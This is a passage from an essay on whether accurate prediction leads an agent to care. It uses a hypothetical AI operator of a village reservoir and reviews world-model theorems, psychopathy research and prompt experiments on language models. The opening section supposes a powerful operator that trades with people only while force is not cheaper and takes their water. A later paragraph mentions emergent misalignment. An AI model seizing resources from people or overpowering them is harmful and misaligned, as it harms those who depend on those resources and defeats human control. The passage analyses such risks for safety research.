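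Hall's argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by concentrating on what they do best and trading with others. This gives the operator a reason to trade with the villagers rather than ignore them, but a much stronger operator can also take what it wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that their agents trade only while trade gains them more than force or other means would. They think Waser's expectation is reasonable as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

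The villagers also wouldn't be safe just because the operator had found richer resources elsewhere. It could use those and the village's water too, unless the water wasn't worth the effort of taking it. Any resistance would add to that effort, but a powerful operator could overcome it more easily.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* describes an exception that could make cooperation last. An agent may gain by changing its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it. Suppose the villagers could inspect the operator's goals and would help install the machines only if it would keep supplying the village afterwards. If their help was valuable enough, an operator that cared only about electricity would have an instrumental reason to make a commitment to the village a lasting part of its goals. It would then keep the gates open even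 when it no longer needed the villagers.

This would work only if the villagers could tell a real commitment from a pretence and the operator could not undo the change later. The operator would also need a reason to make the deal. Once it could install the machines without the villagers' help, they would have little to offer, so they would need to secure the commitment before then.

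## Whether accurate prediction produces connected representations

The first of the three claims behind the argument from prediction to care is that accurate prediction produces connected representations. This claim matters because an operator that wants only electricity may forecast the lake well, but it will leave the gates shut if it never connects the cisterns to its crew. Researchers have proved that agents with certain abilities must contain a predictive model of their world. But others have trained networks that predict almost perfectly and still have an incoherent model of what they are predicting.

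### What a capable agent must know

Conant and Ashby's theorem states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem proves much less than the claim, because it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby call this set of responses a model even if the response is the same in every state, so a gate that is always open could count as a model of the river.

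Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can reach many different goals. They assume that:

- the world has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of moving between them stay the same over time
- the agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other
- the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances
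- for every goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals in order, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

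Suppose a release of water has a 90 per cent chance of filling the cisterns. The formula gives these limits on the error, in percentage points:

| Sub-goals the operator can handle | It does at least 90% as well as possible | It does at least 10% as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14 | 42 |
| 101 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 1,001 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

Even a rather unreliable operator must therefore have learned a lot about the valley if it can carry out long enough plans.

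In the proof, the operator chooses between two goals. Both require it to bring the lake to a certain level and open the gates ten times. It achieves the first goal if the cisterns fill at most $r$ times, and the second if they fill more than $r$ times. The second goal has a 74 per cent chance of success when $r$ is 8, but a 35 per cent chance when $r$ is 9. A perfect operator will therefore switch from the second goal to the first when $r$ rises from 8 to 9. Anyone who sees it switch there can work out that a single release fills the cisterns between about 84 and 93 per cent of the time. More trials narrow this range, but it is less exact if the operator is imperfect.

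Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's last assumption because they failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered an accurate model from them. The model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The length of the goals matters. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at single-step goals even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, an operator that only has to choose the best gate setting for the next reading can succeed by learning only which setting is best.

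Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot observe the whole state, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance on a set of test goals. It also shows why an agent with incomplete observations needs a memory. Suppose the gauge gives the same reading after two different weeks, but the cisterns have a 90 per cent chance of filling after one and 10 per cent after the other. An operator that remembers which week it was can bet correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the two weeks are equally common, an operator that treats them alike will be right only half the time.

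### What the theorem leaves out

These theorems show that a capable agent's choices contain predictive information, but not how the agent organises it. The recovered model is a list of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. An agent could store these as separate entries in a table or derive them all from a few laws of hydraulics, and the theorem would hold either way. Richens and colleagues add that their proof does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

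The agent's goals also have to test the relevant part of the world. Nayebi writes that no such theorem can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that real agents are specialists that often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever their tasks do not involve. It also proves, for a simple class of agents, that any imperfect agent will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. The condition that Richens and colleagues place on every goal therefore becomes very hard to meet as goals get longer.

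Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, researchers can infer the transition's probability quite precisely from its choices. For goals of depth 100 in their experiments, they put the possible error at 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent under the earlier formula. They then placed a key and a door in a maze at transitions that had passed this check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper. A practical drawback is that researchers need a good estimate of the true probability before they can carry out the check.

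An operator that produces electricity might be like the agent in the maze, with an excellent model of the turbines and a worthless one of the village. It would know about thirst only if its goals had required it to.

Even a goal about the village may not be enough if it refers to what the operator observes. Cifuentes points out that his theorem requires goals stated in terms of the real state of the world. If goals refer only to observations, an agent can perform perfectly without knowing the world behind those observations. An operator whose goal is "the cistern gauge reads full" has to know what moves the gauge, but may never need to represent anyone drinking.

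The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which causes a different problem for ethics. The proof needs this assumption because the agent must keep returning to the same state to repeat the trial, but it rules out anything irreversible. If a villager dies of thirst, no sequence of gate settings will bring back the state in which he was alive, so the theorem does not cover some of the harms that matter most. Its guarantee is also weak for rare events. If a release has a 1 per cent chance of flooding a house, an operator that does 90 per cent as well as possible on goals of depth 101 could still have a model that is wrong about that chance by 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the whole risk.

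An agent that predicts accurately can also lack some causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can reach all its goals without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other. The operator might know how often low cisterns and closed workshops will occur together after each gate setting, but not whether the workshops close because the cisterns are low. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of what each action tends to do is not, in general, enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the cisterns fill after 90 per cent of releases and on 10 per cent of days without one. We could not tell from those figures whether opening the gates last Tuesday would have saved a particular household. People often need to answer such questions when they decide who is responsible for a harm.

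### Good predictions from a bad map

The theorems start from agents that act. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on prediction alone leads a network to a coherent picture of its subject. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of turns and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next turn. The networks never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links between them.

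The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns they predicted were legal, they usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their internal activity appeared to encode where the taxi was. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that the networks' predictions implied, it looked very little like Manhattan. Streets ran in physically impossible directions, and flyovers passed over other streets. The networks' ability to plan routes broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

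A game shows how a model with such a bad map can score so well. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and any column that is not full is a legal move. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full until near the end of the game. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the true structure if it allows exactly the legal next steps after every possible sequence. But a network that is almost perfect at predicting single steps may still be far from that structure.

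They therefore propose two better tests. If two routes end at the same intersection, the network should allow the same continuations from both. If two routes end at different intersections, it should find the continuations that are legal from one and not from the other. Both tests check the connections between pieces of knowledge, which the rate of legal turns does not measure. The tests also show the limits of Li and colleagues' method, which uses a simple function to read a feature from a network's activity. A network can encode the taxi's location well enough to pass that kind of test and still not combine the locations into one map.

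Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict the paths of planets in systems it had never seen. They compare this with the history of astronomy, in which Johannes Kepler predicted orbits from geometric patterns and Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with laws that also applied to many other things. To test whether the transformer was using something like Newton's law, they fine-tuned it on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it was, it should have generalised easily from these examples.

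Instead, the network's predicted forces fitted a nonsensical law. The law also changed depending on which slice of the data the researchers used, so the network seems to have learned separate rules for particular cases. Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to group different boards together if they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also found that models whose generalisations matched the true structure more closely did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on it.

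A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so a network that has seen only orbits has little information about the mass that Newton's law requires. The test may have been unfair for this reason, but that does not explain why the network used different laws for different parts of the data. The experiment shows only that the network could learn to predict orbits without learning a single law.

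These experiments show that a high rate of correct predictions is poor evidence of a coherent map. They leave open whether the largest current models have coherent maps, because the networks tested were small and learned from a single kind of data. A large language model has to predict physics textbooks as well as numbers, so connecting orbits with forces is more useful for its predictions.

### Fractured and entangled representations

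Two networks can also produce identical results and differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred variations from the networks that drew them. The researchers used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train the others to reproduce the same pictures.

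In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing a single connection could open the skull's mouth or make it wink while leaving the rest of the face mostly unchanged. Similar changes to the conventionally trained network distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles something, such as the symmetry between the two sides of a face, in several separate places when one would do, and "entangled" means that features that ought to vary separately change together.

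The same faults would be serious in the operator. A fractured model might contain one rule for thirst in the upper village and an unrelated one for thirst in the lower village, so correcting the first would leave the second wrong. In an entangled model, correcting the electricity forecast might change the forecast for the villagers' health.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have this problem too. Their evidence comes from tiny networks that draw one picture each, and a network that has to draw millions of faces would gain much more from learning symmetry once. The Picbreeder networks also had an unusual history, because visitors kept changing what they selected for. Still, the comparison shows that correct output does not guarantee good organisation, even when the output is identical down to the pixel.

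### Do different networks reach the same picture?

Comparisons between networks suggest a more optimistic view. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real things on a cave wall. On this view, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same world, so networks trained on either should come to treat the same things as similar.

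"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision and language models using captioned pictures. For each picture, it measured whether the other pictures a vision model treated as most similar had captions that a language model also treated as similar. Better language models agreed more with vision models. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and the paper leaves open whether this shows real convergence or large remaining differences.

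Jha and colleagues found stronger support among text models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of text. The researchers trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's without giving it any text that both models had processed. This probably worked only because the two sets of embeddings had a similar overall shape. However, such models learn from similar human writing, so they could share its mistakes as well as its truths.

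Nayebi gives conditions under which two agents must converge. If both do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither makes any distinction that the tests do not require, their memories will be the same apart from the labels they use. This supports the hypothesis but also limits it. Agents with different goals face different tests, so they have less reason to converge. Even agents that do equally well on the same tests may differ in the extra distinctions they make. For example, one operator could keep track of which households have infants while another does not, if nothing they are tested on depends on it.

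Two networks could also agree even if each had learned only a patchwork of rules, since a translator could turn one patchwork into the other. The evidence for convergence strongly suggests that the world and its texts shape what networks learn, but it does not show that each network has connected the things it has learned.

### Changing one fact

If the facts in a language model are well connected, changing one should change the facts that follow from it. For example, if engineers change a model's answer about who the prime minister is, its answer about who is married to the prime minister should change to the new one's spouse. Researchers can make such edits by adjusting a small part of the network, and in 2023 two groups tested whether the facts that follow change too.

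In *MQuAKE*, Zhong and colleagues asked edited models questions that take several steps to answer. The models often gave the new fact correctly when asked for it directly, but did very badly when they had to combine it with other facts. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen and colleagues collected 5,000 edits and checked whether models also updated the facts that follow from each one. For example, a person who gains a new parent may also gain siblings. The editing methods often failed to make these further changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

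That last result suggests that the editing methods are partly at fault. A model that can work out the consequences of a fact in its prompt has some of the right connections, and the edit may have changed only the model's answers to one kind of question. These studies also used older models, and newer ones that reason at length before answering may do better. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact is stored in one place in the model and all its consequences follow from there.

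These results also contrast oddly with emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice about cars led a model to recommend bank robbery. That narrow training changed the model's behavior much more broadly than logic required, whereas editing a fact often failed to change what a model said about the fact's consequences. The comparison is rough because the training methods differ, but it suggests that what a language model has learned may be connected more tightly by what one sort of character would say than by what follows from what.

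Systems that act in the world can also have this problem outside the network. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) observes that agents built on language models usually have parts of a world model scattered across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and control code, which makes them hard to inspect and update. An engineer might correct the village's population in the operator's database while the program that schedules releases keeps using the old figure.

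### The right connections

An accurate model does not connect everything to everything else, because most things in a valley have little or no effect on most others. The price of a farmer's hat, for example, does not help the operator predict tomorrow's lake level. A model that connects the two because they happened to rise together last summer will forecast worse.

Independence also makes a large world possible to learn. Suppose the operator keeps track of 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it rained and whether the cisterns are full. If the facts might depend on one another in any way, a complete model needs $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ probabilities. If they form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before, 39 are enough. An operator with limited experience could estimate 39 probabilities well, but it would never see most of the million combinations.

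In such a chain, distant facts still bear on one another through the facts between them. The gates affect the cisterns and the cisterns affect thirst, so opening the gates usually relieves thirst. But once the operator knows how full the cisterns are, the gate setting tells it nothing more about thirst:

$$P(\text{thirst} \mid \text{gates}, \text{cisterns}) = P(\text{thirst} \mid \text{cisterns})$$

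Suppose the operator's model also had a direct link from gates to thirst. Its forecasts might be just as good in an ordinary year. But if the pipe from the river to the cisterns broke, the operator would open the gates, see from its gauges that the cisterns were empty, and still expect the villagers to be less thirsty. It would overlook people who needed help because of the extra link.

Whether a connection is right can also depend on what the agent uses it for. The lake usually falls on days when the villagers hang out their washing, because both depend on dry weather. An operator that only forecasts can therefore use the washing to predict the lake's level. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) holds that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes when something intervenes in it, as well as how observations vary together. A model that meets this standard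 will predict that taking in the washing has no effect on the lake, so an agent using the model can still forecast from the washing but won't plan to change the lake's level by moving it.

The pressure towards accuracy can therefore add a missing link between the cisterns and the crew, but it can also remove a false one between the villagers and the turbines.

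## Whether understanding changes what people do

An operator that correctly understands how everything in the valley is connected may still keep the gates shut. Anyone who expects care to come from prediction must also claim that knowing about consequences, other minds and harm motivates an agent to act. Psychologists can test this claim on people because they can measure understanding and caring separately, and can sometimes train one without the other.

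### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy have shallow emotions and feel little empathy or guilt, and many of them lie to, exploit or attack others. If they know right from wrong as well as anyone else, they come close to being real amoralists, people whose moral judgements do not move them.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. They counted an offender as psychopathic if he scored at least 26 on a checklist that clinicians fill in from records and long interviews, though North American researchers usually require 30. The best-known such dilemmas concern a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version a bystander can flip a switch that sends it towards one person instead, and in another he can stop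 it by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path.

All three groups were less willing to cause harms that required physical contact, such as pushing the man, and the groups did not differ significantly. The psychopathic offenders also gave ordinary answers to questions about how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. In a separate stress test, however, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopathic offenders.

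The paper's title overstates this result. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference, and in 4 of the 11 dilemmas where harming one person would benefit others, these men were more permissive by 20 to 40 per cent. Dilemmas are also a poor test of moral knowledge, since thoughtful people disagree about whether to push the man. And the researchers asked each man whether he *would* do it, not whether it would be right. That difference may matter, because *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that only the first varies with psychopathy. Cima and colleagues also didn't measure how much the men cared about anyone. They inferred the men's indifference from their crimes and flat emotions, which seems reasonable.

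Other researchers have found gaps in what psychopathic people understand. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential study in which Blair found that patients legally classified as psychopathic struggled to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people think hitting a waiter is wrong in a way that wearing pyjamas to his restaurant is not. Someone who considers both equally forbidden knows the rules but seems not to know why some matter more. Cima and colleagues object that such studies used scenarios designed for children, and that young people with psychopathic tendencies make the opposite mistake by calling most of the acts permissible. Adult offenders may also have a reason to condemn everything if they think their answers could affect their release.

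Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 others and found a narrower difference: the psychopathic offenders were more lenient about people who harmed someone by accident. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three further studies, in which psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening others but hardly affected judgements about physically hurting them. The judgements about fear also predicted aggression for gain.

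This gives some support to McDowell's view that an onlooker who remains unmoved has failed to see something. A person who hardly responds to other people's fear may never learn how bad it is to be threatened. But in that case his lack of feeling explains the gap in his knowledge, so teaching him about fear wouldn't necessarily make him kinder.

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants, most of them students or members of the public with varying degrees of psychopathic traits. The studies used either sacrificial dilemmas like the footbridge or tests of moral reasoning, in which people typically rank the reasons that bear on a case such as stealing a drug to save one's wife. The researchers calculated how strongly psychopathy went with unusual answers, on a scale where 0 means no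 relation and 1 a perfect one:

| Studies included | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 0.16 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.10 |
| Published | 0.18 |
| Unpublished | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.14 is small. If psychopathy and unusual judgement both follow a bell curve, about 54 per cent of people who are above average on one will be above average on the other, compared with 50 per cent if the two are unrelated. The figures for moral reasoning and for unpublished studies could be due to chance. The 0.14 may also overstate the gap in understanding, because Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as unusual, though a convinced utilitarian would also be willing.

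They also combined six studies in which 4,294 people said which concerns were relevant to their moral judgements. Those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17), although the correlation for harm was not significantly stronger than those for other concerns. Giving little weight to harm looks more like indifference to it than ignorance of it.

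*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an attempt to test whether psychopathy makes people misjudge what society condemns or gives them different personal standards. American online workers read a set of dilemmas and said either whether they themselves found an act acceptable or whether society would. If psychopathy only made people misjudge society, it should have affected both sets of answers equally. The results suggested that both explanations are partly right.

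Psychopathic people therefore probably understand a little less about right and wrong than others do, especially where fear is involved. But the gap seems much too small to explain how some of them treat people.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Some brain injuries reduce a person's moral feelings but leave most of their moral judgements unchanged. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps connect emotions with decisions, and people with damage to both sides of it often have trouble feeling empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Cima and colleagues describe two studies of such patients from 2007, one by Koenigs and colleagues and the other by Ciaramelli and colleagues. In both, the patients judged most dilemmas as other people do, but were more willing to approve of acts like pushing the man off the footbridge.

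This could mean that people normally need emotions to see that pushing him is wrong. Cima and colleagues suggest instead that some other process makes the judgement and emotions adjust its strength. The patients would then still think it bad to push the man, but less bad than other people do.

Philosophers are interested in these patients because many of them learned right from wrong long before their injuries. Adina Roskies has argued that they are a counterexample to motivational internalism. On her account, they understand moral words and make sincere moral judgements, but lack the motivation and bodily responses that usually go with those judgements.

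Critics reply that a patient who says what a person in a story ought to do may not be judging that he himself ought to do anything. Or he may have some moral motivation that is too weak to overcome his other impulses, and a missing bodily response does not rule this out. Many of these patients make disastrous decisions about their own money and work, so their problem may be a general failure to act on what they know. Michael Smith's weaker form of internalism already allows for such people.

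These replies probably defend internalism successfully. They give much less support to the idea that understanding leads people to care, because the patients kept most of their knowledge of right and wrong but lost much of the feeling that goes with it.

### Whether ethicists behave better

Moral knowledge might still improve the conduct of people whose feelings are intact. If so, we would expect ethics professors to behave better than their colleagues. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, giving to charity and answering students' emails. They also observed some of the behaviour directly.

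Schwitzgebel reported in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) that ethicists did not behave significantly better than the other two groups of professors on any issue. Their conduct matched their stated views more closely than other professors' did on voting, but less closely on charity. Philosophers were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, yet they reported eating it about as often.

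In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust review all their research on the subject and conclude that the average ethicist's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of professors in other fields. According to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019), Philipp Schönegger and a colleague later used the same methods with 417 German-speaking professors. Schwitzgebel counts their results as further evidence for this conclusion.

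Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, treat these findings as a challenge to anyone who thinks that explicit reasoning has much power over moral conduct. The challenge is weaker for questions about duties such as answering students and calling one's mother. A chemist knows about these duties as well as an ethicist does, so a career in ethics adds little knowledge that would help. The surveys also can't show how the professors would have behaved without their training. Perhaps some people take up ethics because they find it hard to be good, and studying it brings them up to the average.

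The finding about meat is harder to explain away, because the philosophers' opinions about eating it differed from their colleagues' but their reported meals did not. Practice in argument may even help people justify eating what they already intended to eat.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Unlike the surveys, an experiment can test whether learning an argument changes what people do, by teaching it to some people and comparing them with others who did not study it. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports such an experiment with 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Singer, who is known for his arguments against eating meat, and Cokelet both expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, after his work on professors, expected no detectable change.

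About half the students read a ten-page article by James Rachels against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute video that included footage of factory farms. The others did the same with an article and a video about giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

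The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. These are the percentages of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat:

| Subject of the class | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Eating meat | 51.6 | 45.3 |
| Giving to charity | 51.6 | 51.9 |

The students who had studied meat ethics gave up roughly one meat purchase in eight. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by the same researchers, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, also reported a fall, in a study of 730 students. It cites a separate experiment by Jalil and colleagues that found one too.

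Whether the argument caused the change is less clear. The teaching assistants chose which subject to teach, and those who taught the classes on meat were all vegetarians who knew the study's purpose. They may have influenced students a good deal, because the share who came to think factory-farmed meat unethical ranged from 27 per cent under one assistant to 59 per cent under another. A third of the students in these classes watched the whole video, and the footage may have affected them more than the argument did. The researchers also gave students a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, and only 10 per cent of those who used it chose a meal without meat or fish, whichever subject they had studied.

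Arguments can also fail to persuade. Students who read that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries while others starve were slightly less inclined to avoid luxuries than students who had read about meat. They may have resented the challenge, or they may have realised how much they would have to give up, which is far more than ordering a different lunch requires.

Even if Rachels's argument did change what students bought, it probably appealed to a concern they already had. Most people think animal suffering is bad, and an argument can make them connect that belief with what they order. The researchers did not measure how much each student cared about animals beforehand, so this is only the most likely explanation. But a student who did not mind animal suffering could follow every step of the argument and order the same food as before.

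### Training perspective-taking and compassion separately

The classes on meat combined reasoning with upsetting pictures and a teacher's example. The ReSource project, a nine-month study of mental training, did more to separate understanding from caring. Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, report how the training affected the generosity of 332 adults.

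The training had three parts, each lasting three months. One taught attention to the present moment and to the body. Another cultivated gratitude, care and compassion. The third taught people to observe their own thoughts and take other people's perspectives. Two groups completed all three parts but did the compassion and perspective-taking parts in different orders. Another group received only the compassion training, and 90 people received none.

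Before the project began and after each part, the participants took a set of tests. They divided money with strangers, decided how much of €50 to donate to charities, and chose whether to use their limited supply of keys to help another player through a maze. The researchers combined these and similar measures into a score for altruistic behaviour.

Compassion training raised this score by 0.20 standard deviations, and by 0.30 relative to people who had no training. The larger figure means that the average person in compassion training improved more than roughly 62 per cent of the untrained people did. Neither attention training nor perspective training had a significant effect. But perspective training does seem to have taught people something, because *Know Thy Selves*, another paper from the project, reports that learning to understand oneself increased the ability to understand others.

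These results are evidence against the idea that understanding other people is enough to make someone more generous, but they are not decisive. A small effect of perspective training could have gone unnoticed, and the main tests compared each kind of training with no training, not with the other kinds. Compassion training unsurprisingly worked better, since its exercises included practice in wanting to help. Perspective training also taught a general skill and, unlike the class on meat, did not tell anyone that a particular purchase was hurting someone.

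All three kinds of training made people describe themselves as kinder and more helpful. But the changes in how they described themselves were almost uncorrelated with the changes in their behaviour (correlation −0.02). This is a reason to be cautious when people report that an insight, such as the Buddhist insight into no-self, has made them more compassionate.

### From people to other minds

People can evidently understand much about right and wrong, and about what hurts others, without caring much. In those who do care, new understanding can change what they do, especially if it shows them that an easy choice affects something they already care about. Both findings fit the view that knowledge directs concern without creating it. To show that knowledge creates concern, a study would have to find that people who were indifferent to others began to care after learning more about others' lives,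 without any training of their feelings, and none of these studies did.

The positive results may not apply to minds very different from ours. Böckler and colleagues suggest that compassion training works by activating a biological system that evolved to make parents care for their young. If they are right, teachers of ethics and meditation can count on nearly every student already having this system. A reservoir controller did not inherit one, so unless its training has supplied a substitute, teaching it about thirst might improve only its forecasts.

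Machines may not share the gaps in psychopathic people's understanding. People seem to learn what fear is partly by feeling it, so a lifelong lack of feeling may keep psychopathic people from understanding some of what makes fear bad. A machine could learn from millions of descriptions to predict fear without feeling any. It might then correctly judge all the cases that psychopathic people get wrong and still care no more than they do.

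The people in these studies also differ from one another far less than possible minds do. A weak relation between moral understanding and conduct among students and prisoners can't show how a mind that understood much more than any of them would behave. Someone who thinks that deep enough understanding brings care could say that nobody in these studies understood deeply enough.

The negative result transfers best to other kinds of minds. If even one person understands what his victim suffers and is not moved by it, then that much understanding is not enough to make a mind care regardless of how it is built. The fall in meat purchases is evidence only about minds that already care about something the argument mentions.

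## Whether understanding changes what AI systems do

Researchers can run experiments on an AI model that they could never run on a person. They can put it in the same situation a hundred times, change one paragraph of what it reads, and see whether it acts differently. They can also ask it whether an act is wrong and then give it a chance to commit that act. But developers train nearly all of these models to behave well, so when one does, it is hard to tell how much its understanding contributed.

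### Prompts about interdependence and care

Laukkonen and colleagues expect an AI that grasps interdependence to look after others, and they tested this idea by giving models different prompts. Their paper exists in more than one version, and the one that reports two experiments gives effect sizes of 0.96 and more than 7.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o answered 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests about such things as violent crime, self-harm and hate speech. It answered them once with an ordinary prompt and once with each of six prompts that told it to reflect in some way. GPT-4o also graded the answers out of 100:

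| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Examining its own assumptions | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles together | 74.7 |

The effect size, Cohen's $d$, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores around them:

$$d = \frac{74.7 - 59.4}{16.0} \approx 0.96$$

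If the scores follow a bell curve, the average answer with all four principles scored better than about 83 per cent of the ordinary answers. Every prompt except the emptiness one produced a statistically significant improvement.

The non-duality prompt included a claim about the world, that the wellbeing of all beings is interdependent, but it also included instructions to avoid adversarial behaviour and to consider everyone the answer might affect. The boundless care prompt included an instruction to put the relief of suffering first. A model that simply follows instructions would score better with either prompt. The prompt about assumptions did not mention interdependence, but it did include an instruction to think about possible harms and ethical considerations. It raised the score by 9.4 points, compared with 11.8 for the non-duality prompt, and the 2.4-point difference could easily be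 due to chance.

A compassionate manner also raised the grade, since wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together counted for 40 per cent of it. A rise of 38 points on those three criteria would account for the whole improvement, even if the answers were no less harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted to manipulate his girlfriend into staying with him. With the ordinary prompt, the model refused and suggested an honest conversation. With all four principles it also refused, in warmer and more Buddhist language. In another example, a user asked for the easiest way to attack someone's character. With the ordinary prompt, the model explained how to do it and added a warning, whereas with the four principles it recommended a respectful conversation. So the prompts probably changed some of the model's conduct as well as its tone.

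The second experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other, but if only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, played ten-round games against opponents that always, sometimes or never cooperated. Laukkonen and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination of prompt and opponent. With the ordinary prompt, the model cooperated fully only with the opponent that always cooperated. The prompts about boundless care and non-duality made it cooperate far more, even with the opponent that never cooperated.

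Copies of one model with the same prompt tend to play alike, so dividing a change in their play by the small spread between them can give an effect size as large as 7. For example, a rise in cooperation from 20 to 90 per cent would have an effect size of 7 if the typical spread was 10 points. The effect size shows that the prompts changed the model's play very reliably, but it is much weaker evidence of why they did.

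Laukkonen and colleagues also found that most of the prompts increased the two players' combined reward, and they conclude that the model became more prosocial without becoming naive. The combined reward cannot show this, because it can also rise when the opponent exploits the model. Suppose the opponent betrays in all ten rounds. If the model does the same, each player gets 10, for a total of 20. If the model always cooperates, it gets nothing and the opponent gets 50. An operator that behaved like this would keep releasing water to a farmer who took more than his share every week, leaving the rest of the village without that water.

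### Telling a model something or telling it how to behave

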